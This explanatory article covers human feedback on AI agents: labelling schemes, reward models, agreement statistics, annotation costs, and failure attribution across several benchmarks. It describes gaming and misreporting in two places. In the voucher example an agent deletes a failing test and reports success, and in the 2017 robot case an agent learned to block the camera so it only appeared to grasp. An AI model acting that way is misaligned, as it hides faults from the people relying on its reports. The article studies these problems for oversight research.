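# Human feedback on AI agents as a training and oversight signal

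## What human feedback on an agent is and how it is used

Human feedback on an AI agent is any judgement of the agent's work that a person makes and someone can later use. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. Researchers call the full record of one attempt, including the agent's messages, its actions and the results it got back, a run or trajectory. An annotation is a label or comment that a person attaches to all or part of a run. Developers train agents on human judgements and test automated judges against them. Developers and users also use these judgements to supervise agents already at work.

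A person can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but an agent may take dozens of actions before it reports back, and some of their effects never appear in the report.

### One run and the ways to judge it

Take an invented example. An online shop's checkout crashes whenever a voucher covers the full price, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The run goes like this:

1. The agent searches the code and finds the function that calculates tax.
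2. It writes a short script that reproduces the crash. The function divides by the discounted total, which is zero.
3. It wraps the whole function in an error handler that returns a tax of zero whenever anything goes wrong.
4. It runs the tests. One fails, because that test expects an error when a price is negative.
5. It deletes the failing test.
6. It runs the tests again, and all of them pass.
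7. It reports that it has fixed the crash and asks for permission to push the change to the shared code.

An *outcome label* is a judgement on whether the whole run succeeded. Here a reviewer who tries a voucher and reads the final report may well write "success", while one who reads the changed lines will probably write "failure", since the handler now hides every other fault in the function. Labellers therefore need a definition of success. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that users forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6 but not for buying a warranty nobody requested. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, ask experts three questions about each run of a web agent: did it reach the goal, did it do anything unnecessary that could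 have side effects, and did it keep repeating the same actions? A reviewer answering these questions can flag the deleted test whatever she decides about success.

A *step label* is a judgement on a single action. Steps 1 and 2 are clearly good and step 3 is clearly bad, but the labels for later steps depend on the labelling rules. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses +1 for a step that advances the task, −1 for a wrong or harmful step and 0 for reasonable exploration that leads nowhere, such as following a valid link to a missing page. After an error, labellers also give −1 to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. On a strict reading, steps 4 to 7 all get −1. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which studied mathematical solutions, used labels only up to the first mistake.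 Under that rule, the labels end at step 3, and the deletion of the test, arguably the worst thing the agent did, gets no label. In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators who mark a step as incorrect must also rewrite it, and the model continues from the rewritten version.

Suppose the developer runs the agent a second time, and this time it adds a check for a zero total, leaves the tests alone and takes three times as long. A reviewer who says she prefers the second run has given a *comparison*. Comparisons are attractive largely because she doesn't have to decide how good either run is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people give consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores. But a comparison doesn't show whether the preferred run was any good or which step made the difference.

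*Free-text feedback* is a comment in ordinary language, such as "You hid the error instead of handling a zero total. And never delete a test to get the others to pass." This comment identifies two steps, explains what was wrong with one, and sets a rule for future runs. A comment that explains what was wrong with a particular action is a *critique*.

The developer may also write nothing and undo the change the next morning, or rephrase her request and start again. This is *implicit feedback*, behaviour from which someone else has to infer her opinion. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with explicit feedback, which an observer gives consciously. Implicit feedback takes no effort from the user, but it is ambiguous, since she may have undone the change because the shop had stopped issuing vouchers.

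At step 7 the agent waits for an *approval*. If the developer refuses, the bad change never reaches the shared code. The other forms of feedback can't block a bad change on their own, because a reviewer usually gives them after the agent has acted.

### Outcome supervision and step supervision

Training on outcome labels is called outcome supervision, and training on step labels is called process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines both formally. If step *h* of a run earns a reward *r<sub>h</sub>*, process supervision reveals every *r<sub>h</sub>*, whereas outcome supervision reveals only their sum. The paper treats a preference between two whole runs as an extension of outcome supervision, because it also concerns total reward.

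A developer who has only labels for whole runs must work out which steps deserve the credit or blame, a problem known as credit assignment. A crude solution is to give every step the label of its run. How many steps this mislabels depends on the task. In the 1,000 runs that Fan and colleagues collected, labellers judged 64.3% of steps correct in failed runs on a test of multi-turn tool use, but only 25.5% in failed runs on a set of multi-hop questions. Successful runs also contained errors, in 3.8% to 14.0% of steps across the four sets of tasks. *CUARewardBench* (2025) deliberately includes such cases, labelling bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones. It counts a step as correct if the step raises the probability that the run succeeds, so its step labels depend on how its outcome labels define success.

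The best-known evidence for step labels comes from mathematics. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 of them on 75,000 solutions and trained a model to pick the best of many attempted answers. Its picks were correct on 78% of a set of hard problems, clearly better than those of a model trained on final answers. Because the two models had learned from very different data, the researchers also ran a more controlled comparison at small scale, using a large model in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two approaches on grade-school problems. None of these experiments involved an agent whose actions change a web page or a file.

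"Process" has a second sense in the literature on agents. Rosset and colleagues' process score is the share of points an agent earns on a list of criteria for the task, excluding criteria that turn out not to apply. It is meant to measure how well the agent worked given what its environment allowed. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

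### From a judgement to a change in behaviour

A label changes nothing until someone feeds it into the agent. The most studied route runs through a *reward model*, a model that developers train on human judgements so that it can score work no human has looked at. When the judgements are comparisons, developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula. Let *R(A)* be the sum of the scores that the model gives to the steps of run A. The formula turns two such sums into a probability that a person prefers A to B:

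$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The predicted probability that a person will choose one run over another depends only on the difference between their totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice. If the model gave run A an 88% chance, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if she chose B. A tie counts as half a vote for each run. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is obviously better. The trained reward model then scores the agent's attempts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent to score higher.

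This recipe goes back to their 2017 experiments, on agents far simpler than today's. The agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games, and a person saw pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one. For the robots, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each. The agents learned a good deal in most of the games, but with human labels they never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) puts the agent's simulated experience over that period at about 70 hours. DeepMind (2017) announced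 that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, and gave the backflip as an example, but according to the paper, the researchers themselves judged the backflip clips.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. A coding agent's run takes longer than that to judge, and much of the later research on agent feedback arose because reading such runs is laborious.

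Developers can also train the agent's underlying language model without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains it on the preferred and rejected examples themselves, and fine-tuning can teach it to imitate good runs. Developers get good runs by keeping those that reviewers marked as successes or by having people repair the bad steps, as in *ToolComp*. The agent learns from everything in a run, so if a hurried reviewer passes the voucher fix, it learns from the deleted test too. This is why Lù and colleagues rate automated judges mainly by precision, the share of runs marked successful that actually succeeded.

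The remaining way to use feedback leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer adds a rule such as "never delete a test to get the others to pass" to the agent's standing instructions, or the agent stores the remark in a memory that it consults on later tasks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the stage at which they use language, and treats persistence as the main difference between them. A correction during a run affects that run, and later ones too if the agent keeps it in memory, while training affects every future interaction. A person can read a stored rule and delete it, but a bad rule keeps causing errors until it is removed. Much of the feedback in the survey comes from test results or other models, so the successes it reports are little evidence of how well comments written by people work.

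### Supervising agents and testing judges

In an audit, people read an agent's past runs to learn what it has been doing, often with questions about safety. Annotators for *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) labelled 2,264 actions of computer-use agents as aligned with the user's task or as one of three kinds of misaligned action. In *ATBench* (2026), people diagnose where the risk in an unsafe run came from, how the agent failed and what real-world harm would follow. In live approval, people judge an action before it takes effect.

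No human reads most runs, so developers use automated judges, often an *LLM judge*, which is a general language model prompted to grade the work. They usually check these judges against human labels. *OSReward* (2026) tests automated judges of computer-use agents against verdicts from three people, who independently labelled every run that passed a filter for technical faults.

A mistaken label does different damage in each of these uses. Scattered errors among thousands of training comparisons partly cancel out, and the 2017 method allows for 10% of answers being random. When a developer wrongly approves a push to the shared code, other correct approvals don't offset the mistake. Fan and colleagues give wrongly sent emails and deleted files as examples of actions an agent can't undo. Errors in an answer key are harder to notice, because they lower the scores of good judges and can raise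 those of bad ones.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

A researcher who calls human labels reliable may mean that labellers agree with each other, that the labels track what matters (such as whether the code is sound), or that they still track it after developers have trained an agent to earn favorable labels.

Agreement is the easiest of these to measure and the one researchers most often report. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

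$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each labeller says yes. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, label 100 runs and answer two questions about each:

| Question | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
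|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run succeed? | 45 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Does it contain a certain rare flaw? | 2 | 86 | 6 | 6 | 88% | 85% | 0.18 |

Each reviewer says yes 51 times on the first question, so chance agreement is 0.51² + 0.49², or about 0.50, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. Each says yes 8 times on the second, so chance agreement is 0.08² + 0.92², or about 0.853, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.18. Raw agreement is 0.88 on both questions, but on the second the reviewers flagged 14 runs between them and both flagged only two, so their labels are of very little help in finding the flaw.

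Published figures for agents mostly resemble the first row. Fan and colleagues report 89.1% agreement on step labels and a kappa of 0.767. Their labellers could consult official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, which may have led them to the same answers. The final labels matched the models' suggestions only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of independent judgement. This is reassuring, but both labellers could still have relied on the same hint where a step was hard.

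*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports raw agreement of 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% on success labels for the runs of three agents, with kappas of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.86. The third agent has the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa. Its two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, which happens when roughly 95% of the verdicts are the same.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. Three annotators who diagnosed 50 unsafe runs for *ATBench* matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 after a colleague had removed uninformative steps such as waiting or clicking on empty space. Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's but works for more than two labellers.

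Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the labels track what matters. Two hurried reviewers who each try a voucher and write "success" agree completely, but both have missed the deleted test. Shared guidelines can also lead labellers to agree on a wrong label. Rosset and colleagues discuss a user who asks an agent to book a table through one website and gets the table through another. They assume that the user mainly wants the table and won't mind, unless the request says otherwise. Labellers who follow that rule will agree even when the user did mind. To check this kind of reliability, someone has to compare the labels with outside evidence, such as what users say or whether the code still works a month later.

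Training can also make human labels less reliable, because it changes the behaviour that people are judging. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object while human evaluators watched through a camera. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators could presumably judge the clumsy attempts early in training, but they misjudged a behaviour that training had selected for looking right. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth visible. Reviewers of today's agents can make the same mistake because they may see only part of what an agent did, and training directly on users' approval makes the mistake more likely.

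Training can go wrong even when every label is correct. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human's comparisons with ones generated from the game's true score, and collected all of them at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward model had been trained only on early play and had captured only part of what the score rewarded. They concluded that people need to keep supplying judgements while the agent learns, so that the reward model is trained on the agent's current behaviour.

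## What it costs to label every step of a run

Labeling every step of a present-day agent's run may take one person 20 hours, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA. The contractors who compared clips of simulated robots in 2017 needed three to five seconds per comparison. The NVIDIA researchers had people label 305 runs of computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. One task asks for a quarterly business review consisting of a spreadsheet with a chart, a written report and a slide deck that reuses the chart. The average run has 55.1 steps, and the longest has 149.

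An older benchmark, OSWorld, scores agents by running a program that checks the files they leave behind, so an agent that fails at the first stage of a long task and one that fails at the ninth both score zero. To tell them apart, Wang and colleagues split the 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before it. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them.

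### Four questions about each step

The annotation guidelines give a small example. A user wants the agent to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. That makes four subgoals. Suppose the agent now clicks the "New Slide" button. The annotator answers four questions in a fixed order:

1. Which subgoal was the agent working toward? Here it is the second. The annotator can also answer "none" if the step has nothing to do with the task.
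2. Is that subgoal feasible in this environment? It isn't if, say, a required file is missing or the application has crashed.
3. Did the step make observable progress? A click that misses the button gets a "no". So, usually, does checking work that the agent has already confirmed.
4. Did this step complete the subgoal for the first time?

If an annotator answers "none" or "no" to an early question, every later answer must be "no". Annotators judged the subgoal infeasible at about 15% of steps and saw progress at about 60%, so earlier answers often determined the last ones. At those rates, annotators made roughly three and a half decisions per step to produce four labels.

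The four questions measure a step's progress, and none covers whether the step did any harm. If an agent deleted an unrelated file on its way to the next subgoal, that step would get the same labels as a click on empty space. Finding dangerous actions would require a different question. The guidelines mention a separate safety rating for the whole run, but the paper reports no results from it.

### Annotators and reviewers

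A vendor recruited 25 annotators and reviewers, over half of them in India and the rest in Nigeria, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Annotators needed at least a bachelor's degree and six months' experience of labelling computer-use agents. Before starting, they had to pass an English test, complete Linux training and pass a test on it, and label two sample tasks, which were checked against reference answers. Tasks that involved code went to people with a technical background. Annotators were not allowed to use language models, and the team looked for repetitive answers and odd working times to catch anyone who did.

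The project also discarded tasks that would have been hard to label consistently. Annotators rated the clarity of each goal from 1 to 5 and skipped any goal that scored below 5.

At first, an experienced reviewer read each annotator's labels and sent back comments until the annotator had fixed the problems. The reviewers' objections were precise, but Wang and colleagues found that reviewers struggled to give comprehensive feedback on such long tasks. This makes sense because a reviewer will catch labels that look wrong, but can't easily notice a plausible mistake without working out the answer herself.

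So the team changed the procedure to have the reviewer label the entire run first, without seeing the annotator's work. The software then highlighted every difference, and the reviewer commented on each step where she still disagreed. If she disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the task went back to the annotator. This probably catches more errors, but it requires a second full pass through every run.

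### At least 16 hours a task

The labelling took more than 5,000 person-hours, or over 16 hours a task. The 25 people each worked at least 200 hours on average, or five full-time weeks.

The dataset has 67,264 labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps. In the 5,000 hours of work, the team produced at most about 13 labels an hour and spent nearly 18 minutes of working time on each step. Four labels per step account for the whole count, so it seems to leave out the reviewers' blind labels. If the 5,000 hours include the reviewers' work, and reviewing took about as long as annotating, one careful pass through an average run took about eight hours. That fits the 5 to 20 hours that annotators spent on a task, depending on its length.

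Wang and colleagues don't publish the annotators' pay rates, though they say the annotators knew them before starting. Pay presumably varies a good deal across the five countries, so any dollar figure based on the known hours of human work would be a guess.

### How independent the two sets of labels were

Wang and colleagues measured reliability by comparing the annotators' labels with the reviewers' blind labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.987 for the subgoal targeted, 0.847 for feasibility, 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion. They present these figures as the agreement one would expect between two independent annotators.

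The reviewers hadn't seen the annotators' labels, so their labels were independent, but the annotators' may not have been. Each annotator labelled a run, received comments and could then revise, and the paper doesn't state which version was compared. If it was the revised version, the annotators had already changed some answers to match the reviewer's, and the kappas are too high by an unknown amount.

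The figures suggest, but don't prove, that the kappa of 0.869 was calculated from labels made before the review. If annotators and reviewers both saw progress at about 60% of steps, that kappa means they disagreed about progress on roughly 6% of steps, which is above the 5% limit for sending a task back. But a reviewer who saw the annotator's answer might have decided that her own was wrong, and that disagreement would have remained after the review.

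Even if the labels predate review, the rules explain some of the agreement. A step can target only the previous step's subgoal or the one after it, so an annotator rarely has more than two serious candidates, which makes a kappa of 0.987 less surprising. The annotators also worked from the same corrected list of subgoals, for tasks that had passed a strict clarity test. Labelling feasibility and progress took more judgement. For example, a menu option may seem not to exist until the agent opens the right submenu. If a step adds a feature to some code but also introduces a bug, annotators can reasonably disagree about whether it is progress.

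### An automated judge at 82 cents a run

Wang and colleagues then tested 14 models on the benchmark. At the pace of the original labelling, people would have needed about 70,000 hours to judge those runs. The team put the same four questions to an LLM judge instead, after comparing several candidates' answers with the human labels. Each candidate received a whole run in one request, including every screenshot and the agent's stated reasoning. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could accept requests that large.

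The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100, except in the row on subgoals. F1 combines the share of a judge's "yes" answers that were right with the share of true "yes" cases it found. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. Both judges ran at their highest reasoning effort.

| | People | Best judge (GPT-5.6-Sol) | Cheapest judge (GPT-5.6-Luna) |
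|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Subgoals with the right final status | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| Cost per run | 16 hours or more | $0.82 | $0.05 |

The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, is nearly as good as people at recognising what the agent was trying to do and whether it succeeded, but it is poor at judging whether a subgoal was feasible. It scored 61.9 on feasibility, compared with 91.6 for humans. A judge that called every subgoal feasible would score about 46, because "no" is the right answer at only 15% of steps. GPT-5.6-Sol answered "no" at just 5.1% of steps. It did better with reasoning switched off, answering "no" at 9.7% of steps and scoring 67.5.

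Two details of the scoring affect how much these gaps mean. The judges' answers on completion are scored only at steps where they answered the progress question correctly, so 94.3 leaves out many of the confusing steps. The share of subgoals with the right final status doesn't have this restriction, and the best judge comes within two points of people on that measure too. The human scores also appear to come from comparing the reviewers' blind labels with the annotators' labels. If the annotators had already revised theirs, the human scores are inflated and the true gaps are smaller, but it would take a lot of revision to explain a 30-point gap on feasibility.

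The benchmark's main score is the share of tasks in which an agent completes every feasible subgoal. It avoids the judge's worst weakness because people label which subgoals are feasible, and the judge labels only which ones the agent completed. The more detailed measures depend on the judge's assessment of progress. For example, 89.0% of Claude Opus 5's clicks advanced a subgoal, compared with 39.0% for MiniMax M3. Judge error is unlikely to produce a 50-point gap, but it could easily reorder models that are two or three points apart.

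Wang and colleagues give a total of $249.60 for the best judge. According to their appendix, they multiplied the number of tokens by OpenAI's public prices, without the discount for cached input. The total is consistent with one pass over all 305 runs, at 82 cents a run. People would have had to work for about five cents an hour to match it. But the total excludes the tens of prompt designs that the team tried first, and the team needed the human labels to find out that the judge could be trusted on completion but not on feasibility.

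Wang and colleagues have so far used the labels only to evaluate agents, and they leave using them as rewards in reinforcement learning to future work. Training might need many more labels. Collecting 800,000, as Lightman and colleagues did, would take about 60,000 hours at 13 labels an hour. It is unknown whether training an agent would need close to that many.

### What reviewers do in ten minutes, half an hour or two hours

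Other studies report much shorter times, mostly because they ask reviewers for less. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), by Badave, Borse and colleagues, reports the shortest, at 8 to 12 minutes for each run of a system that answers questions about industrial equipment. Reviewers looked for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role didn't support. In one four-step run, the anomaly detection tool returned nothing, but the system told the user it had found anomalies in a chiller's water flow. The reviewer recorded whether the run contained a hallucination, of what type and where, wrote a short explanation, and then compared her verdict with a language model's.

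At that speed, all 225 runs take 30 to 45 hours, less time than three tasks take in OSWorld-Pro. The total is low partly because only one person reviewed each run, so the study's kappa of 0.456 measures agreement between reviewers and the language model and can't show how far two people would agree. The model's verdict was also in the same file as the run. Reviewers were told to ignore it at first, which is weaker protection against its influence than software that hides it.

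Three data scientists annotated *Counsel* (2026), by Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, taking about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a data-analysis run with code. LLM judges had already flagged suspicious steps, and the annotators decided whether each flag was right and well explained. They didn't search for other errors, so any that every judge had missed would stay missed. Pisupati and colleagues accepted this to save labour. The times are a fair measure of how long it takes to check an LLM judge's flags.

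People who have to find the errors themselves need longer. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators went through each model call and tool call in order. They recorded each error's location, category, evidence, description and severity, then rated the whole run. This took 30 minutes for a run on GAIA, a set of research questions, and 40 minutes for a run on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. Four rounds of verification at 20 minutes each brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. In the samples for which *TRAIL* gives counts, a run had roughly 21 calls on GAIA and 15 on SWE-bench, so the full process took about five minutes per call on GAIA and eight on SWE-bench. OSWorld-Pro took longer, at 18 minutes per step, but its runs also had more steps, which explains much of the gap between its sixteen hours per run and *TRAIL*'s two.

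Two hours of work did not guarantee good labels. The verifiers changed between 5% and 6% of the calls they reviewed, which *TRAIL* interprets as high agreement. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found systematic problems in the same dataset. For related errors, annotators sometimes marked the tool's part of the record and sometimes the model's, and some of their written explanations contradicted the text they had marked. Verifiers who start from finished labels may accept them too readily, so four rounds of review can miss problems that a single pass by someone who hadn't seen those labels would have exposed.

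Labeling whole runs takes less time than labeling every step, but the total can still be large. *OSReward* spent roughly 800 hours collecting three verdicts per run, reviewing disagreements and rechecking the hardest cases. Its annotators also rated the successful runs for wasted steps and for how well the actions matched the request.

### Cheaper ways to label steps

One way to save time is to label fewer steps. *When Actions Go Off-Task*, which left out uninformative steps, has about four labelled actions per run. Leaving out such steps works for finding actions that depart from the user's request, but it would not work for measuring wasted effort, which includes idle clicks.

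Another is to let a model draft the labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps, and calls labelling them by hand alone prohibitively expensive. At OSWorld-Pro's pace, it would take almost 19,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then read each complete run and decided every label. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranges from 0.78 to 0.94. Both people saw the same draft, however, so some of that agreement may come from following Claude. OSWorld-Pro avoids this problem by banning language models, which is probably one reason its labelling takes so long.

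Better software could save some time without affecting the labels. *OSReward* built its own annotation website, while Badave and colleagues exported each run as a PDF. *Annotrace* (2026) argues that annotation schemes tied to one study and one file format are hard to reuse, and offers a tool that converts six formats into steps people can label. The tool can also have a model answer the questions first, which brings back the risk that people follow the model's draft answers.

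Money and software help less when the question is hard. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science read complete runs to find the step that caused each failure. Two annotators of the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

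## Finding the step where a long run went wrong

*LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs, which average 156 steps. Travel planning accounts for 685 of them, and the rest involve software repair, terminal work, web browsing and service tasks. In each run, components with different roles share the work. In the travel runs, for example, one agent looks for lodging, another arranges transport and a third checks the plan. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students identified the root-cause step of each failure and the role responsible, and explained their choice in writing.

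The students typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each run, or about 13 seconds a step, which is too little time to consider every action carefully. To help them navigate the log, a DeepSeek model summarised each part without suggesting what caused the failure. The students still had to cite evidence from the original log.

### Which error counts as the root cause

The root-cause step is the earliest recorded step to introduce a decisive error that nobody had repaired by the end of the run. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second carries it out, the instruction is the root cause. If the instruction was sound and the second agent departed from it, the second agent's step is the root cause. Later steps that reuse or reveal the error don't count, nor do checks that fail to catch it.

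Under these rules, the decisive error in the voucher example is the error handler at step 3, not the deleted test, because that error was already in the code by step 5.

The students recorded the role separately because a log can misidentify who took a step. In one software run, the root-cause step is listed under the terminal's name, but the terminal was only relaying another agent's report that the work was finished. A required file was still missing.

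### A nightly price taken for a two-night total

One of the travel runs shows how hard the rules are to apply. A user wants a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 72, a search returns prices for several places to stay. The lodging agent notes down five of them, which the log splits into steps 73 to 77, and mistakes each nightly price for the two-night total. For example, step 73 lists one apartment at "$483 for 2 nights", and step 74 lists another, Lefferts Garden, at "$317 for 2 nights".

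The agent recommends Lefferts Garden at step 83, and the planner divides what seems to be left of the budget between food and activities. A verifying agent approves the budget. When it rechecks the lodging after the transport changes, it again takes $317 as the price of both nights. Near the end, the manager agent notices that the allowance for food and activities should be $257, not $357. It corrects that figure but not the lodging cost. Two nights cost $634 and the flights cost $596, so lodging and flights alone come to $1,230, which is over budget.

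The benchmark's label identifies the lodging agent and step 73 as the source of the error. That is reasonable because the misreading first appears there, but one could argue for step 74 because the apartment at step 73 was not used in the plan. An exact-match score would count these two answers as a disagreement, even though the agent produced both steps in a single output. One could also attribute the error to the search, whose results didn't include whether prices were per night.

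This run might have failed even if the agent had read the price correctly. The official evaluator rejected the plan for breaking commonsense rules and never ran its budget test.

### How far apart the students were

For 294 of the runs, at least two students independently submitted valid labels, giving 310 pairs of labels. The two students agreed on the role in 66.1% of pairs and on the exact step in 40.3%. They chose steps within five of each other in only 50.3% of pairs.

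| Distance between the two steps | All 310 pairs | 205 pairs that blamed the same role | 105 pairs that blamed different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

Two students reviewing the same run usually chose either the same step or steps far apart. The large gaps suggest that they had different accounts of why the run failed. Much of the disagreement came from deciding which role was to blame, but even students who blamed the same role chose steps more than 20 apart in a quarter of cases.

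The 40.3% agreement on steps is still far above chance, since two people guessing at random in a run of 156 steps would almost never match. The 66.1% agreement on roles is less impressive than it looks, because the service tasks have only two roles and one of them is responsible in 89 of 108 runs. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 71% of the time.

Practice may have raised agreement. In an earlier trial on 100 runs, students chose the same step in only 24.7% of pairs. The team then improved how they searched the logs and recorded evidence, but left the definition and rules unchanged. Since the later figure comes from different runs, some of the increase may be due to easier cases.

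The agreement rate also limits how accurate a single student could have been. If each run has exactly one right answer and students make mistakes independently, two students who are each right with probability *q* will both be right with probability *q*², which can't exceed the 40.3% of cases in which they agreed. So *q* is at most about 63%. If students tend to share misconceptions, their accuracy is lower still. If some runs have several defensible answers, "accuracy" isn't well defined for those runs.

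### What a settled label hides

When students' answers matched exactly, the team kept them. Otherwise, two experts reviewed the task, the full log, the evaluator's verdict and the students' written reasons, then chose a label. In a final check of all 1,200 runs, the team dropped 60 because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. The experts had better information than any single student, so their labels are probably more accurate. But no second group of experts repeated the work, and *LongRCA Bench* doesn't estimate how often the two groups would have agreed. Of the 1,041 runs in the main phase, 747 had a valid label from only one student, so in most cases the experts had no disagreement between students to notice.

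The released data give one role, one step and one explanation per run, so users can't tell a run on which two students agreed immediately from one on which they were 100 steps apart. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) has the same limitation. Its three annotators kept going until they all agreed, so its unanimous labels don't show whether they agreed at first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps every annotator's verdict on each step, on the grounds that experts can reasonably disagree about what the agents should have done. Its users can distinguish steps that every annotator blamed from steps that only some did.

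Finding the step where a run went wrong is hard in shorter runs too. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs that average 22 steps. They call a step decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. Annotators therefore have to imagine how the run would have gone with that step corrected. Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each on the labels, were unsure about 15% to 30% of them, and settled those by discussion.

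In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude reread 88 of these runs and find the earliest error that led to the failure. Claude picked the same step as the experts in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. In most of those 11, the experts had blamed a real error that the agents later repaired. The researchers checked the 11 cases by hand but report no wider human check of Claude's answers. Claude was also answering a slightly different question from the experts, so the 37 runs where it picked an earlier step don't show that the experts were wrong.

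A text search of the logs showed that in 26 of the 58 runs from one of the systems, the model provider's content filter had blocked the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. That agent may well have made a mistake before the crash, but a developer could not learn from the label that there was a crash.

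### Why another study reports much higher agreement

*Failure as a Process* reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, which seem to contradict all this. Its annotators worked in pairs and started from Claude's drafts, and its root-cause labels cover 1,184 failed runs.

Clearer questions may be part of the explanation. In one run, the agent tries at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command fails without an error message, and the agent assumes it worked. By step 6 it is committed to building a website in the wrong place, and it gets no sign of trouble until a command fails at step 23. The annotators recorded step 2 as the decisive error, step 6 as the point after which the agent never recovered, and step 23 as the first visible sign of failure. A student who had to give one answer could have hesitated between them. *Verifying the Verifiers* also suggests that a simpler question helps. When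 the only issue was whether the agent or a defective task had caused a failure, the best automated judge reached a kappa of 0.833 with human verdicts.

The runs were also shorter. Failed runs had a median of 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. A single agent did the work, so annotators didn't have to decide whether the error came from another agent's instruction. This probably helped a lot, because the *LongRCA Bench* students rarely agreed on a step when they blamed different roles. Length can't fully explain the difference, though, because the Who&When experts were often unsure about even shorter runs.

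A third reason is that the figures measure different things. The 0.94 is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose two annotators are always exactly three steps apart, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other, and that each one's answers have a standard deviation of 12 steps across runs. With the common choice of squared distances as weights, the result is

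$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\text{observed mean squared distance}}{\text{mean squared distance expected by chance}} = 1-\frac{3^2}{12^2+12^2}\approx 0.97$$

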